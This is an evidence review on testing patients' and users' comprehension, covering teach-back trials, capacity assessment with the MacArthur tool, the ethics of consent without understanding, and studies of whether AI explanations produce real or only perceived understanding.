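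*Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (Glaser et al., 2020) reviewed 52 studies of consent for medical and surgical procedures. It counted an intervention as successful if patients who received it scored significantly higher on comprehension than those who had standard consent. Six of 14 written interventions, 15 of 27 audiovisual ones and 11 of 13 interactive digital ones succeeded. Conversations that included teach-back, or a test with feedback, succeeded in all three trials.

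| Trial | Patients | What the researchers added | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fink and colleagues, 2010 | 575 having one of four operations in the US | Patients restated key points before signing | 71.4% | 68.2% |
| Bennett and colleagues, 2009 | 99 having spinal injections in the US | Patients repeated 12 points without error | 7.4 out of 10 | 5.5 out of 10 |
| Kesänen and colleagues, 2016 | 100 having spinal surgery in Finland | Patients took a test, saw the corrections and discussed them with a nurse by phone | 21.6 out of 27 | 15.4 out of 27 |

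Counting successes treats these results as equal, although the gain was about 23 percentage points in the Finnish trial and about three in the Veterans Affairs trial. The Finnish patients also did not do teach-back. If the final test reused questions from the test they had gone over with the nurse, some may have remembered the answers. Still, they were nearly six points ahead after six months, so they had not just memorised the answers for a day.

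Bennett and colleagues also had a third group, who looked at diagrams of the same 12 points instead of repeating them. This group scored 7.3 out of 10, almost the same as the teach-back group, which did better than the ordinary consent group.

Glaser and colleagues could not combine the results into an average effect because the studies used such different tests, and 81% of the studies used tests that were neither validated nor adapted from validated ones. They judged 44% of all 52 studies, including the one by Bennett and colleagues, to be at high risk of bias and none to be at low risk.

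The reviewers also compared interactive interventions of every kind. All eight that included teach-back or a test with feedback improved comprehension, as did seven of the nine that included neither. This is only weak evidence that checking people's understanding helps, because if both kinds worked equally well, both failures would still fall in the group without checking about a quarter of the time by chance.

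Tests with feedback looked less effective in an earlier review of consent to research, *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura et al., 2013). Only one of three such interventions significantly improved understanding, compared with three of six that gave participants a longer discussion. But with three trials in each review, one success in this review and three in the later one are not very different results, and a quiz with feedback differs from teach-back.

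The result for longer discussions matters more because it suggests another explanation for teach-back's successes. Teach-back gives patients more time with a clinician, and they might have learned as much from a few more minutes of ordinary conversation. To rule this out, researchers would have to give the comparison group the same amount of extra conversation without asking for a restatement. It's hard to say how much the extra discussion helps, because the review by Nishimura and colleagues gives the average gain as 0.53 standard deviations in its abstract but 1.03 in its results section.

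People with low literacy may benefit most from teach-back, since it doesn't depend on reading. Tamariz and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the informed consent process for research subjects with low literacy*, found only six studies of ways to help them, only one of which was randomised. Teach-back gave the most promising results, but there were too few controlled comparisons to show that it works better than other methods for this group.

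### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants, in which parents and other caregivers learned how to look after a child's health. They found moderate-certainty evidence that programmes with teach-back helped caregivers give the right dose of medicine, and low-certainty evidence that caregivers knew more about medicines or safe doses.

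Many of the programmes combined teach-back with pictograms, dosing syringes or demonstrations, so the benefits may have come from any of these. Chen and colleagues (2018) came closest to isolating teach-back. They used visual aids to show 85 caregivers the recommended amount of fluoride toothpaste, and asked about half of them to do teach-back as well. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far they strayed from that amount.

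The three most recent trials in the review add little about comprehension:

- Frey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot with 26 American children with asthma. They looked at feasibility, symptoms, use of healthcare and caregivers' quality of life.
- Schade and colleagues (2026) taught the caregivers of 78 Brazilian preschoolers about brushing teeth, then measured the children's plaque and oral hygiene.
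- Zelhagh and colleagues (2026) compared teach-back with multimedia and routine education for 60 Iranian children with diabetes and their mothers. HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, fell by about 2.9 percentage points with both teach-back and multimedia. Şenol and colleagues doubt that such brief education could have so large an effect.

*The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior* (2026) assessed knowledge in patients recovering from surgery for a tear in the aorta. Of the 105 who had teach-back, 58 fully mastered the material, compared with 42 of the 105 who had routine nursing. That is a useful gain, but 47 of the teach-back patients still did not fully master the material.

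Reviews of studies with adults disagree about whether teach-back improves knowledge. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge among the most consistent benefits. A 2026 meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues, which Şenol and colleagues cite, found no consistent effect on knowledge. It did find low- or very low-certainty evidence that people became more confident that they could manage their health and followed advice better. The meta-analysis deserves more weight on knowledge because it estimates the size of the effect, while the review by Rosa and colleagues is a scoping review, which only maps the research on a topic.

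Teach-back probably improves understanding a little compared with not checking at all, but nobody has shown that it works better than other uses of the same few minutes.

### Using teach-back as a measurement

A clinician who uses teach-back as a treatment only needs the patient to understand by the end, but a researcher who uses it as a measurement also needs scores to be comparable across patients and graders.

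Passing an informal teach-back doesn't guarantee a high score on a test. In the Veterans Affairs trial, patients in the repeat-back group had to satisfy a clinician before they could sign, yet they got more than a quarter of the test questions wrong. In the trial by Bennett and colleagues, the patients who repeated 12 points without error then scored 7.4 out of 10. The tests may have covered more than the patients had to restate, but neither trial supports treating a successful teach-back as proof of good overall understanding.

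Turning teach-back into a measurement requires a rubric, which is a written description of what an answer must contain to earn each score. Tait and colleagues, in two trials that Glaser and colleagues reviewed, wrote down patients' answers to six questions about a heart procedure word for word. They then scored each answer from 0 for no understanding to 2 for complete understanding. A rubric for the sprained ankle might look like this:

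| Topic | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to avoid | Nothing, or the wrong drug | Ibuprofen | Ibuprofen and similar painkillers, such as naproxen |
| Why | No reason, or a wrong one | It could cause bleeding | It could cause bleeding inside the body, such as in the stomach |
| What to take | Nothing, or an unsafe drug | Paracetamol | Paracetamol, with a safe limit |

The fluent restatement in the earlier example would get 3 out of 6. A pharmacist without a rubric might have given it full marks.

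Different people also need to apply the rubric in the same way. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how often two graders agree, after allowing for the agreement expected by chance. If pₒ is the proportion of answers on which they agree and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Suppose two graders each pass 80 out of 100 restatements and agree on 84 of them. Graders who passed 80% at random would, on average, both pass 64 and both fail 4, and so agree on 68. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5, so the graders achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

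Who grades the answers also matters. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs* (2025), doctors gave patients a one-page summary, explained it and used teach-back to assess their understanding. The doctors had training in grading and written criteria for each level of understanding, which should have made their grades more consistent. But a doctor who has just explained something may accept a vague answer as correct. Graders who did not give the explanation and do not know which version the patient heard have less reason to be generous.

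Researchers must also decide which attempt to score. Suppose 80% of patients can correctly explain one leaflet on their first attempt, but only 40% can explain another. If clinicians then correct every mistake and keep asking until everyone succeeds, the final score will be 100% for both leaflets. To tell which leaflet is clearer, researchers therefore need the first-attempt score, or at least the number of attempts each patient took. A surgeon deciding whether a patient is ready to sign needs the final score, because it shows whether the patient could explain the information before leaving.

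A patient who ends up giving the correct answer may only be repeating the correction they heard a moment earlier. Asking about a new situation, as the pharmacist did, makes it harder to succeed by repeating the correction. Testing people again after a delay shows whether they still remember the correction.

### Words, embarrassment and time

Patients who speak well have an advantage in teach-back. Someone who says "No ibuprofen. Bad for stomach, bleeds inside" may understand the risk better than someone who gives a polished summary of the leaflet. Clinicians can reduce this advantage by using a rubric that scores content rather than style or similarity to their own wording. They can also let patients answer in their first language or demonstrate what they would do.

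Some bias may remain in the comprehension scores. Glaser and colleagues reviewed four studies that looked at health literacy, and three linked limited literacy with lower scores. Patients with limited literacy may have understood less, or they may have had more trouble with the tests.

Clinicians sometimes worry that asking patients to explain something back will seem demeaning. The American Academy of Family Physicians describes a study in which 100 patients watched one video of a doctor using teach-back and another of a doctor asking "Do you understand?" The patients strongly preferred the teach-back video. Watching someone else answer is less stressful than answering, but the satisfaction ratings in the Veterans Affairs trial also suggest that most patients don't mind.

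Staff may find teach-back harder than patients do. *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice* (2026), based on interviews with 18 healthcare professionals and four managers, found that staff needed to use teach-back with real patients to learn it, but that doing so could make them feel insecure when it seemed unnatural.

Time is another obstacle. Teach-back added 2.6 minutes per patient in the Veterans Affairs trial, and 2.3 and 21 minutes in the other two successful trials in the review by Glaser and colleagues. A couple of minutes is not much before an operation, but it adds up over a day of short appointments. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (2022) cites a survey in which only 17% of trainee doctors in internal medicine said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans. An AI system could ask the questions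 without taking a doctor's time, but the patient would still need time to answer.

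## What does capacity assessment add to a comprehension test?

Quizzes and teach-back check whether people have understood what someone told them. Clinicians who assess decision-making capacity also check whether patients believe the information applies to them and whether they can use it to reach a decision. They want to find out what a patient is able to do, which may be more than the patient manages after one hurried explanation.

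### The four abilities

Clinicians and ethicists broadly agree on a model of capacity by the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum. It consists of four abilities:

- understanding information about the illness, the treatment, and its risks and benefits;
- appreciation, which means recognising that the information applies to one's own situation;
- reasoning, which means weighing the options and their consequences;
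- expressing a choice, and keeping to it long enough for someone to act on it.

Suppose a man of 70 has an irregular heartbeat and his doctor recommends warfarin. When the doctor asks him to explain this back, he says that blood can pool in the heart and clot, that a clot could reach the brain and cause a stroke, and that warfarin makes this less likely but makes bleeding more likely. He would pass most quizzes. Then the doctor, who has already repeated the test in front of him, asks whether he thinks he is at risk himself. "No," he says. "There's nothing wrong with my heart. You've mixed up my results with someone else's." He understands the information but does not appreciate that it applies to him, so he turns down the warfarin for a reason unrelated to its risks.

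His doubt would rest on evidence if another cardiologist had looked at the same results and found nothing wrong. A fair assessor would not then hold it against him. It's hard to say in general where reasonable doubt ends. Researchers who use the California Scale of Appreciation look for "patently false beliefs", while others ask whether patients acknowledge the disorder and accept that treatment might help.

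### An interview about one decision

*The MacCAT-T* (Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi, 1997) tested the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, an interview that covers all four abilities. The interview is semi-structured, meaning the interviewer covers set topics but fits the questions to the patient's illness and the treatment on offer. It takes 20 to 25 minutes. The interviewer asks follow-up questions when an answer is unclear and scores each answer 0, 1 or 2.

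| Ability | Topics | Score | A question for the man with the irregular heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The disorder, the treatment, and its risks and benefits | 0–6 | What good could warfarin do, and what harm? |
| Appreciation | Whether he accepts that he has the disorder and that treatment might help him | 0–4 | Do you think this is what is happening in your heart? |
| Reasoning | Consequences, comparisons between options, effects on daily life, and whether his choice follows from his reasons | 0–8 | What makes warfarin better or worse for you than going without it? |
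| Expressing a choice | His decision | 0–2 | What would you like to do? |

The tool has no total score and no official cut-off between capacity and incapacity. A total would be misleading because the man in the example could score 0 for appreciation and still get 16 out of 20 with full marks for everything else. That is 80%, which was the pass mark in the Botswana consent quiz. Clinicians are supposed to look at the four scores separately and combine them with what else they know about the patient.

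Capacity assessment adds to a comprehension test mainly through its questions about appreciation and reasoning, which patients can't answer by repeating the explanation. Its understanding questions are no harder to bluff than a simple teach-back. In one recent study, patients earned full marks for understanding if they could repeat the information about the disease, the treatment, and its risks and benefits.

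### How reliable are capacity scores?

Grisso and colleagues interviewed 40 patients recently hospitalized with schizophrenia or a related disorder, and 40 similar people in the community without mental illness. The patients did worse on average at understanding and reasoning, but many did as well as the comparison group, so a diagnosis alone is a poor guide to whether someone can make a decision.

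Different raters gave very similar scores. Three people rated 20 of the patients and 20 of the others. According to the summary in *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly*, the intraclass correlations were 0.99 for understanding, 0.97 for expressing a choice, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation. An intraclass correlation approaches 1 when nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between the people interviewed rather than between the raters. Test designers usually want at least 0.80 for clinical decisions.

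Raters can agree on their scores even if the questions are bad. According to a 2006 review of 23 capacity instruments, interviewers have to write much of the MacArthur tool's content for each decision, and nobody had checked whether two people preparing an interview about the same treatment would produce equivalent versions. This is a serious problem for anyone adapting the method to AI advice, because nearly every user gets a different reply and would need a different test.

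The reviewers concluded that the MacArthur tools for treatment and for research had the most supporting evidence. Only 11 of the 23 instruments covered all four abilities. Six, including the consent questionnaire QuIC, covered only understanding. Researchers had retested people on only four of the ten instruments for research consent, and the correlations between first and second scores ranged from −0.15 to 0.77. The lowest correlation came from one subscale of the MacArthur research tool in a study of women with depression.

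Instruments also define "reasoning" differently. Some credit patients with it if they can give rational reasons for a choice, some if they can think through its consequences, and some only if they make the choice the assessor considers reasonable. Under the last definition, a patient who disagreed with the assessor would fail, however carefully the patient had thought about the choice.

The scores are hard to check because the obvious standard of comparison is a doctor's opinion, and doctors disagree. Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, had five specialists interview 34 outpatients with schizophrenia without a structured tool and rate them on the four abilities. The ratings varied greatly between specialists. Some variation may have been legitimate, because each specialist simulated a decision from their own field,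 and a patient may cope better with a question about anaesthesia than with one about psychiatric drugs. Even so, a single clinician's impression seems a weak standard for judging a test.

Twenty minutes with a trained interviewer is too long for routine use. *A new brief instrument for assessing decisional capacity for clinical research* (2007) describes a short screening test, the UBACC, that helps researchers identify participants who need a fuller assessment. An AI provider could likewise ask everyone one quick question and save longer ones for people who get it wrong.

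### What a low score can mean

Capacity is an ability, whereas a comprehension test measures what someone has understood. People with capacity can understand nothing about a treatment because nobody has explained it or because the explanation was full of jargon. Two studies from 2026 show how easy it is to confuse capacity with comprehension.

*Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* (Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports MacArthur interviews with 56 patients in Germany who had consented to treatment but not yet started it. They averaged 3.33 out of 6 for understanding, 3.46 out of 4 for appreciation and 4.84 out of 8 for reasoning. According to the interviewers' notes, many did not know their cancer's stage or whether it was curable, and hardly any mentioned the option of treating only the symptoms.

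In *Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Early-Stage Alzheimer Patients*, Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026) gave an adapted version of the same interview to 30 people with early Alzheimer's disease and 30 people without dementia. The Alzheimer's patients averaged 5.08 for understanding, and the others 5.50. This was the only significant difference among the four abilities (P = 0.031), and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for four comparisons. On appreciation, the groups scored 3.97 and 4.00 out of 4, so the questions were probably too easy to reveal a small difference.

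On these figures, people with early dementia understood much more than people with cancer, but this does not show that they were more capable. Vossberg and colleagues explained a hypothetical treatment to the people with dementia during the interview and answered questions about it. The cancer patients had heard about their real treatment from various doctors, whose explanations may have differed, and were about to start it. Their low scores may have more to do with those conversations, or with how hard it is to take in such news, than with any lack of ability. Sommerlatte and colleagues therefore do not treat the scores as judgments of capacity.

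Vossberg and colleagues also tried to improve understanding by showing 14 of the 30 Alzheimer's patients brain scans, a diagram of the drug's effects and the medicine in its box. These patients averaged 4.85 for understanding, compared with 5.27 for the 16 who had only the spoken explanation. The difference was not significant and the groups were very small, so the aids may have helped, harmed or done nothing. But patients who saw the same aids in a pilot had all rated them as helpful. This is another case where people's approval of an explanation did not show how it affected scores.

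### Emotion and values

The man with the irregular heartbeat may be too frightened to accept his diagnosis. The MacArthur interview would detect his false belief but does not score his fear. Franke, Urwyler and Prüter-Schwarte (2022), in *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, object that the interview treats all four abilities mainly as intellectual skills and does not consider whether emotion can be a useful part of deciding. Vossberg and colleagues likewise say that it focuses strongly on cognition, and that clinicians should use it only alongside an experienced doctor's judgement.

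Scoring patients on how well they explain and reason can lead to mistakes in both directions. A severely depressed patient might score well by explaining a treatment perfectly and reasoning consistently from the belief that their life is worthless, even though that belief is a symptom that treatment might remove. Another patient might say, "I watched my sister go through chemotherapy and I won't do it," and earn few points for comparing options, although the refusal comes from experience and settled values.

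Sommerlatte and colleagues found no significant association between the cancer patients' capacity scores and their anxiety, depression or uncertainty about the decision. Distress may not have affected their ability to decide. It may also have had effects that the interview can't detect, or the study may have been too small to find a modest link.

Franke and colleagues note that assessors using the MacArthur tool judged people with mental disorders incapable more often than clinicians did without it. They think it is worse to take a decision away from someone capable than to leave one with someone who isn't, so they prefer clinical evaluation to structured tests alone. Di Fazio and colleagues saw how much clinicians disagreed and want standardised tools used more. The evidence best fits combining the two, since unstructured interviewers are inconsistent and a score alone can miss why a patient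 said something.

### What carries over to users of AI

The appreciation and reasoning questions would be useful for testing whether users understand AI advice, and they don't require any judgement about the user's capacity. Suppose the person with the sprained ankle correctly says that ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause bleeding. Asked "How does this apply to you?", they might reply, "It doesn't really. I've been on warfarin for years and I've never bled." Recall questions would have missed that they don't think the risk applies to them.

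The question "What would change your mind?" tests reasoning. A good answer might be, "If my doctor knew about the warfarin and still said ibuprofen was fine." Someone who answers, "Nothing, the assistant told me not to," will avoid ibuprofen tonight but is relying entirely on the assistant, and would presumably have taken ibuprofen if the assistant had wrongly recommended it. A grader should still give credit to someone who says, "I'd ask the pharmacist," because knowing whom to ask is a sensible way to handle uncertainty.

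As in any comprehension test, users should not lose points for disagreeing with the advice. A user who says, "I know I could bleed, but I can't sleep for the pain and I'll risk one tablet," has applied the advice to their own case and weighed it against something they care about.

Most legal systems presume that adults have capacity unless there is evidence to the contrary, and they assess it for a particular decision at a particular time. The man who can't accept his heart diagnosis may still be able to decide about a knee operation. A provider that labelled a user incapable after a few wrong answers would reverse that presumption, and if it stored the label, it would apply a judgement about one decision to all the others.

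Wrong answers wouldn't be good evidence about a person's ability either, because the AI wrote the explanation and a low score may only mean that the explanation was poor. To assess ability, an assessor would have to explain the matter clearly, check the wording of the questions, try again in another way and rule out tiredness, poor eyesight or difficulty with a second language. An assistant can't do all this after exchanging a few messages with a stranger. Even repeated failure would show only that this person couldn't follow this decision with the help available.

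### Does valid consent require comprehension?

A failed comprehension test is a reason to stop if people must understand what a professional tells them before their consent counts. In a 2003 Lancet article, and again in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007), the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan disputed that requirement. He argued that a volunteer's consent to research can be valid even if the volunteer doesn't understand everything that investigators have to disclose. In his view, people who require comprehension mistake an ideal for a minimum standard, and the requirement would shut down many ethical trials.

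Sreenivasan considers trials in which each participant's likely benefits outweigh their risks, an ethics committee has confirmed this, and the researchers have explained the trial properly. Sreenivasan argues that we require comprehension so that volunteers can protect their own interests, but such a trial already serves those interests. Someone who joins without understanding the risks is therefore no worse protected than someone who understands them. Sreenivasan adds that we accept an ignorant refusal to take part, and asks why we should treat an ignorant agreement differently.

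Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that hardly any trials fit the description. Even a trial that compares two standard treatments usually involves extra blood tests, scans or biopsies, which add risk without directly benefiting the participant. The comparison with refusal also fails. A person who refuses out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody has done anything to their body. A person who agrees permits something that would otherwise violate their rights, so it matters more whether they knew what they were permitting.

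*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) defends the low standard described earlier, under which people must know what they are agreeing to and how to agree or refuse, but need not know the risks. In one of its cases, Miguel has advanced lung cancer and agrees to join an early trial of an experimental vaccine. His oncologist explains the risks carefully and gives him time to ask questions. A week later, after the first injection, she asks whether the risks worry him. "Risks?" he says. "I'm sure this is safe—you're a doctor, after all!"

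Miguel has failed to appreciate the risks, but under Millum and Bromwich's conditions his consent can still be valid, because he knew he was letting her inject him with an experimental vaccine. They argue that we can make sense of someone agreeing to an act without knowing its risks or purpose, but only if the person knows what the act is. For example, someone can agree to lend a friend a car for an hour without knowing why the friend wants it.

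Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, criticizes this position in two ways. A person can agree to a surprise without knowing what it will be, so even a basic description of the act may not always be necessary. But Dougherty also argues that people have to be in a good enough position to decide, which generally means understanding the purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. A patient may still be in too poor a position to give valid consent after a doctor has explained everything as well as possible. On this view, Miguel's consent may be invalid even though his oncologist did nothing wrong.

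Many participants misunderstand risks and randomisation, so if valid consent requires understanding them, as Dougherty holds, a great deal of research has gone ahead without valid consent. Millum and Bromwich avoid this conclusion, but only by separating whether consent is valid from whether it is right to proceed. Their 2021 paper gives the case of Billy, who agrees to have an experimental device implanted in his brain after staring out of the window while the doctor explained it. They accept that his consent may be valid, but still think it may be wrong to enrol him, because researchers have a duty to help people decide well, and that duty grows stronger as the stakes rise. In a case like Billy's, they recommend testing understanding.

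The two sides therefore disagree less about practice than about theory. Both give a surgeon reason to pause before operating on Billy. They disagree over low-risk research, where Millum and Bromwich would usually let a willing but confused volunteer take part. Many experts seem to share that intuition. Millum and Bromwich describe a study by Beskow and Weinfurt in which a panel first agreed on the facts people must understand before giving samples to a biobank, a store of tissue for research. A third of potential participants still didn't understand all of those facts after reviewing the material and retaking the test. After seeing this result, over 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who failed several of the items.

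In *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent*, Bair raises a different objection, to treating understanding as a private mental state that follows once a patient has received the information. Anyone who tests patients already rejects part of this view, since the test would be pointless if good disclosure always produced understanding.

### What a failed test entitles an AI provider to do

Advice alone does not require consent, so the main point from this dispute that applies to AI is the duty both sides recognise to take more care when more is at stake. If a user fails a comprehension question, the provider could explain again, warn the user or withhold something, with each step needing a stronger justification than the one before.

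Any failure justifies explaining again, preferably in different words, as clinicians do in teach-back. This takes a minute of the user's time, and the provider needn't decide whether the user or the explanation was at fault. The user should be free to decline. If many users fail the same question, the provider also has reason to rewrite the original reply. Millum and Bromwich argue that researchers who keep using methods of explanation they know to be confusing, when better ones are available, risk controlling people's decisions illegitimately. A provider with thousands of test results would find it hard to claim it didn't know which explanations were confusing.

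A warning is appropriate when the mistake could hurt someone. The user who thinks ibuprofen is safe because they've gone years without a bleed needs to hear directly that it isn't, and that a pharmacist can check. The decision is still theirs. But people will stop reading warnings if the assistant attaches one to every wrong answer, so it should reserve them for errors that matter.

Withholding is much harder to justify, though this depends on what the provider withholds. Refusing to give information to someone who has misunderstood it usually leaves them worse off. The person with the sprained ankle still has a cupboard full of painkillers but has less information about them. If the assistant instead declines to act, for example by not ordering the ibuprofen, it is more like a surgeon postponing an operation, because the provider is refusing to take part and the user can still go to a shop.

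A comprehension test's mistakes do more harm if the assistant refuses a request after a failed test than if it explains again. Suppose 1,000 people on warfarin ask an assistant to order ibuprofen, and 100 of them don't understand the danger. The test correctly fails 80 of those 100, but it also fails 90 of the 900 who do understand, perhaps because they read the question too quickly. More than half of the 170 people who fail therefore understood the danger. If the assistant explains again, those 90 lose a minute. If it refuses the order, it denies them a medicine they may have good reason to want, for example because their doctor has approved it.

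Let H be the average harm that a refusal prevents for each person who misunderstood, and B the average loss to each person who understood. Refusing does more good than harm only if:

80H > 90B

H must therefore be more than 1.125 times B. A serious bleed is far worse than a delayed order, but H is an average over people who mostly would not have bled, or would have bought the tablets elsewhere anyway. Asking a second question after a clearer explanation would help by letting most of the 90 through. People with limited literacy, or who are using a second language, would still be more likely to fail despite understanding, so they would receive a disproportionate share of the refusals.

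The sum also leaves out the user's right to take a risk knowingly, which they keep even if the provider expects a bad outcome. A provider can decline to order the ibuprofen until the user shows that they know about the risk of bleeding, but once they do, the failed test is no longer a reason to refuse. If the provider still won't place the order, perhaps because it considers the combination too dangerous to supply without a doctor's approval, it should give that reason instead of continuing to test the user.

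## Do AI explanations make people understand, or only more willing to accept?

AI explanations can make people trust a system more and feel that they understand it better. In experiments that tested people's understanding, explanations helped some people and misled others, and people's own ratings were a poor indicator of which group they were in.

### Higher ratings for understanding and trust

Many AI explanations are charts that show, for example, how much each detail of a loan application raised or lowered the AI's estimate of the risk. People without training often misread such charts, so *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether having a language model explain them in words helps.

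Their 128 participants looked at charts for seven AI predictions, on subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. They saw every chart both on its own and with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, they rated on five-point scales whether they agreed that they understood how the model worked and trusted its prediction. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points, to an average of 3.96, and trust by 0.26 points, to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose in all seven scenarios, and also in an earlier study of 63 people, for which GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

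The study can't show whether participants understood the predictions any better, because it included no questions they could get wrong. Truss and colleagues say the explanations may have given people real understanding or only the illusion of it, and they recommend comprehension checks, especially where the stakes are high.

One reason to take the illusion seriously is that participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with an explanation, even though those pages had a six-part text to read as well as the chart. The difference could be due to chance. Some participants may have needed less time to work out the chart, but others probably skimmed.

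The explanations also promoted the AI, because the researchers had told the model to mention any known improvements in accuracy and to support the idea of people and AI working together. Participants who read about the circuit board learned that charts like this one had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. That is a good reason to trust the prediction more, but it doesn't help anyone understand the chart. This scenario had the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points, though it also started with one of the lowest ratings.

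In Truss and colleagues' analysis, perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. People may have trusted the predictions more because they felt they understood them. But participants gave both ratings together, so a good overall impression of the explanation could have raised both. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis does not establish a cause.

### When researchers check

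An earlier experiment suggests that people would lose some of this confidence if they were questioned. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine lending money through a website. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of default and shading that showed how much each detail of the borrower had raised or lowered it. The researchers ran the study with 40 people under a moderator, then with 107 crowd workers online. Participants felt they understood the AI less well after the researchers tested their understanding, just as people feel they understand a zip less well after they have to explain how it works.

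Explanations of single decisions may be especially likely to cause this problem. Someone who sees a bad credit record raise the risk for three borrowers may feel they know how the AI treats bad credit records in general. But the AI may treat such records quite differently when the borrower is married or has a degree, and the shading doesn't show that.

A fall in confidence shows that people had overrated their understanding, but it doesn't measure how much they understood. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured understanding by asking 200 people to predict an AI's decisions. Participants saw a wavy line, with colours marking the part that the AI had supposedly relied on, and predicted whether the AI would put the line in class A or class B. They practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's decision after each, and then took a test on 20 more without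 feedback.

A peak in the important stretch of the line meant class A, and a dip meant class B. The researchers made up this rule instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation looked like. They could then make explanations worse by shifting the colours partly off that stretch.

| Share of the coloured area in the right place | Average correct predictions | Participants who could name the rule |
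|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so people with the two worst explanations learned almost nothing. Still, 40% and 37% of people in those groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct explanations. The difference in test scores between the top two groups could be due to chance.

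Correct explanations did not guarantee understanding either. People got 69% of their predictions right on average, but 23 got at least 80% right and 28 did worse, many of them close to guessing. Of the 23 good predictors, only 12 could name the rule. Nine named a wrong one, and two said they had found no pattern or described only the colours. These 11 may have learned to use the colours without working out what the AI was doing, or they may have known but been unable to put it into words. Nearly half of the good predictors would have failed a test that only asked people to explain the rule.

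Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations on five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.83. But the correlations between ratings and test scores were at most 0.24 overall. They were 0.28 to 0.43 when the explanations were fully correct, and mostly close to zero when they weren't. The ratings were therefore least useful for spotting bad explanations, which is what a developer would most want them for.

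Every participant in this experiment got some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show how much a correct explanation helps compared with none. It does show that people can't be relied on to notice when an explanation points to the wrong thing. Baer and colleagues also review a study by Spitzer and colleagues, in which people classified buildings by architectural style with an AI's help. Those who got incorrect explanations did worse afterwards, when they classified buildings on their own.

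### Reading more into an explanation than it says

People can also misunderstand a correct explanation by adding to it, like the person with the sprained ankle who avoids ibuprofen but assumes naproxen is safe. A quiz that covers only what the assistant said would not reveal the mistake.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of mistake in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* by showing 200 people four types of explanation for an AI's predictions about diseases. For each one, participants judged a statement that the explanation could settle and another that it couldn't, where the right answer was "cannot infer from the explanation".

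One of the explanations was a chart of how a person's predicted risk would change with their body mass index and blood glucose. The chart gave enough information to judge one of two statements, and 85% of participants judged it correctly. The other statement was that body mass index and blood glucose mattered most to the prediction, which the chart couldn't show because it left out the other five factors. Fewer than 39% of participants realised that they couldn't tell whether this statement was true.

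The best result on such statements was only 39%, for counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would have led to a different prediction. These were harder to follow, and 53% of participants correctly judged what they did say. The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that easy explanations are the most likely to mislead. Participants found diagrams of the whole model hardest to follow, but were not significantly better at seeing the limits of those diagrams than those of the easy charts. The study also used only one statement of each kind for each type of explanation, so the wording of a single statement could have made a large difference.

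The results on confidence are more worrying for anyone who relies on ratings. Participants who read too much into an explanation were more confident in their answers than those who correctly said they couldn't tell.

Giving people more explanations does not reliably solve the problem. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One explanation was a set of curves, each showing how an applicant's score would change if one detail changed. All nine used the curves to judge which details had mattered most to the current score, but the curves don't show that. One participant said on-time payments had "the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most".

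The researchers then put three explanations side by side, including one that did show which details had mattered most. Some participants used it to confirm their misreading of the curves. Others ignored explanations that didn't fit what they already believed. A chatbot that answered questions by producing the right chart often failed too, because it never explained what was wrong with people's reading of the first chart.

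The researchers therefore built a chatbot that first explained why the current chart couldn't answer a question and then supplied one that could. They tested it with 316 people. Some had only a chart, either the curves or a bar chart of how much each detail had contributed to the score. Others used the full chatbot or a version that only explained the chart's limits. Everyone then took a test without the chatbot. The table shows how often they recognised that the chart couldn't answer a question.

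| Help before the test | Bar chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits and supplied another chart | 65.7% | 60.6% |

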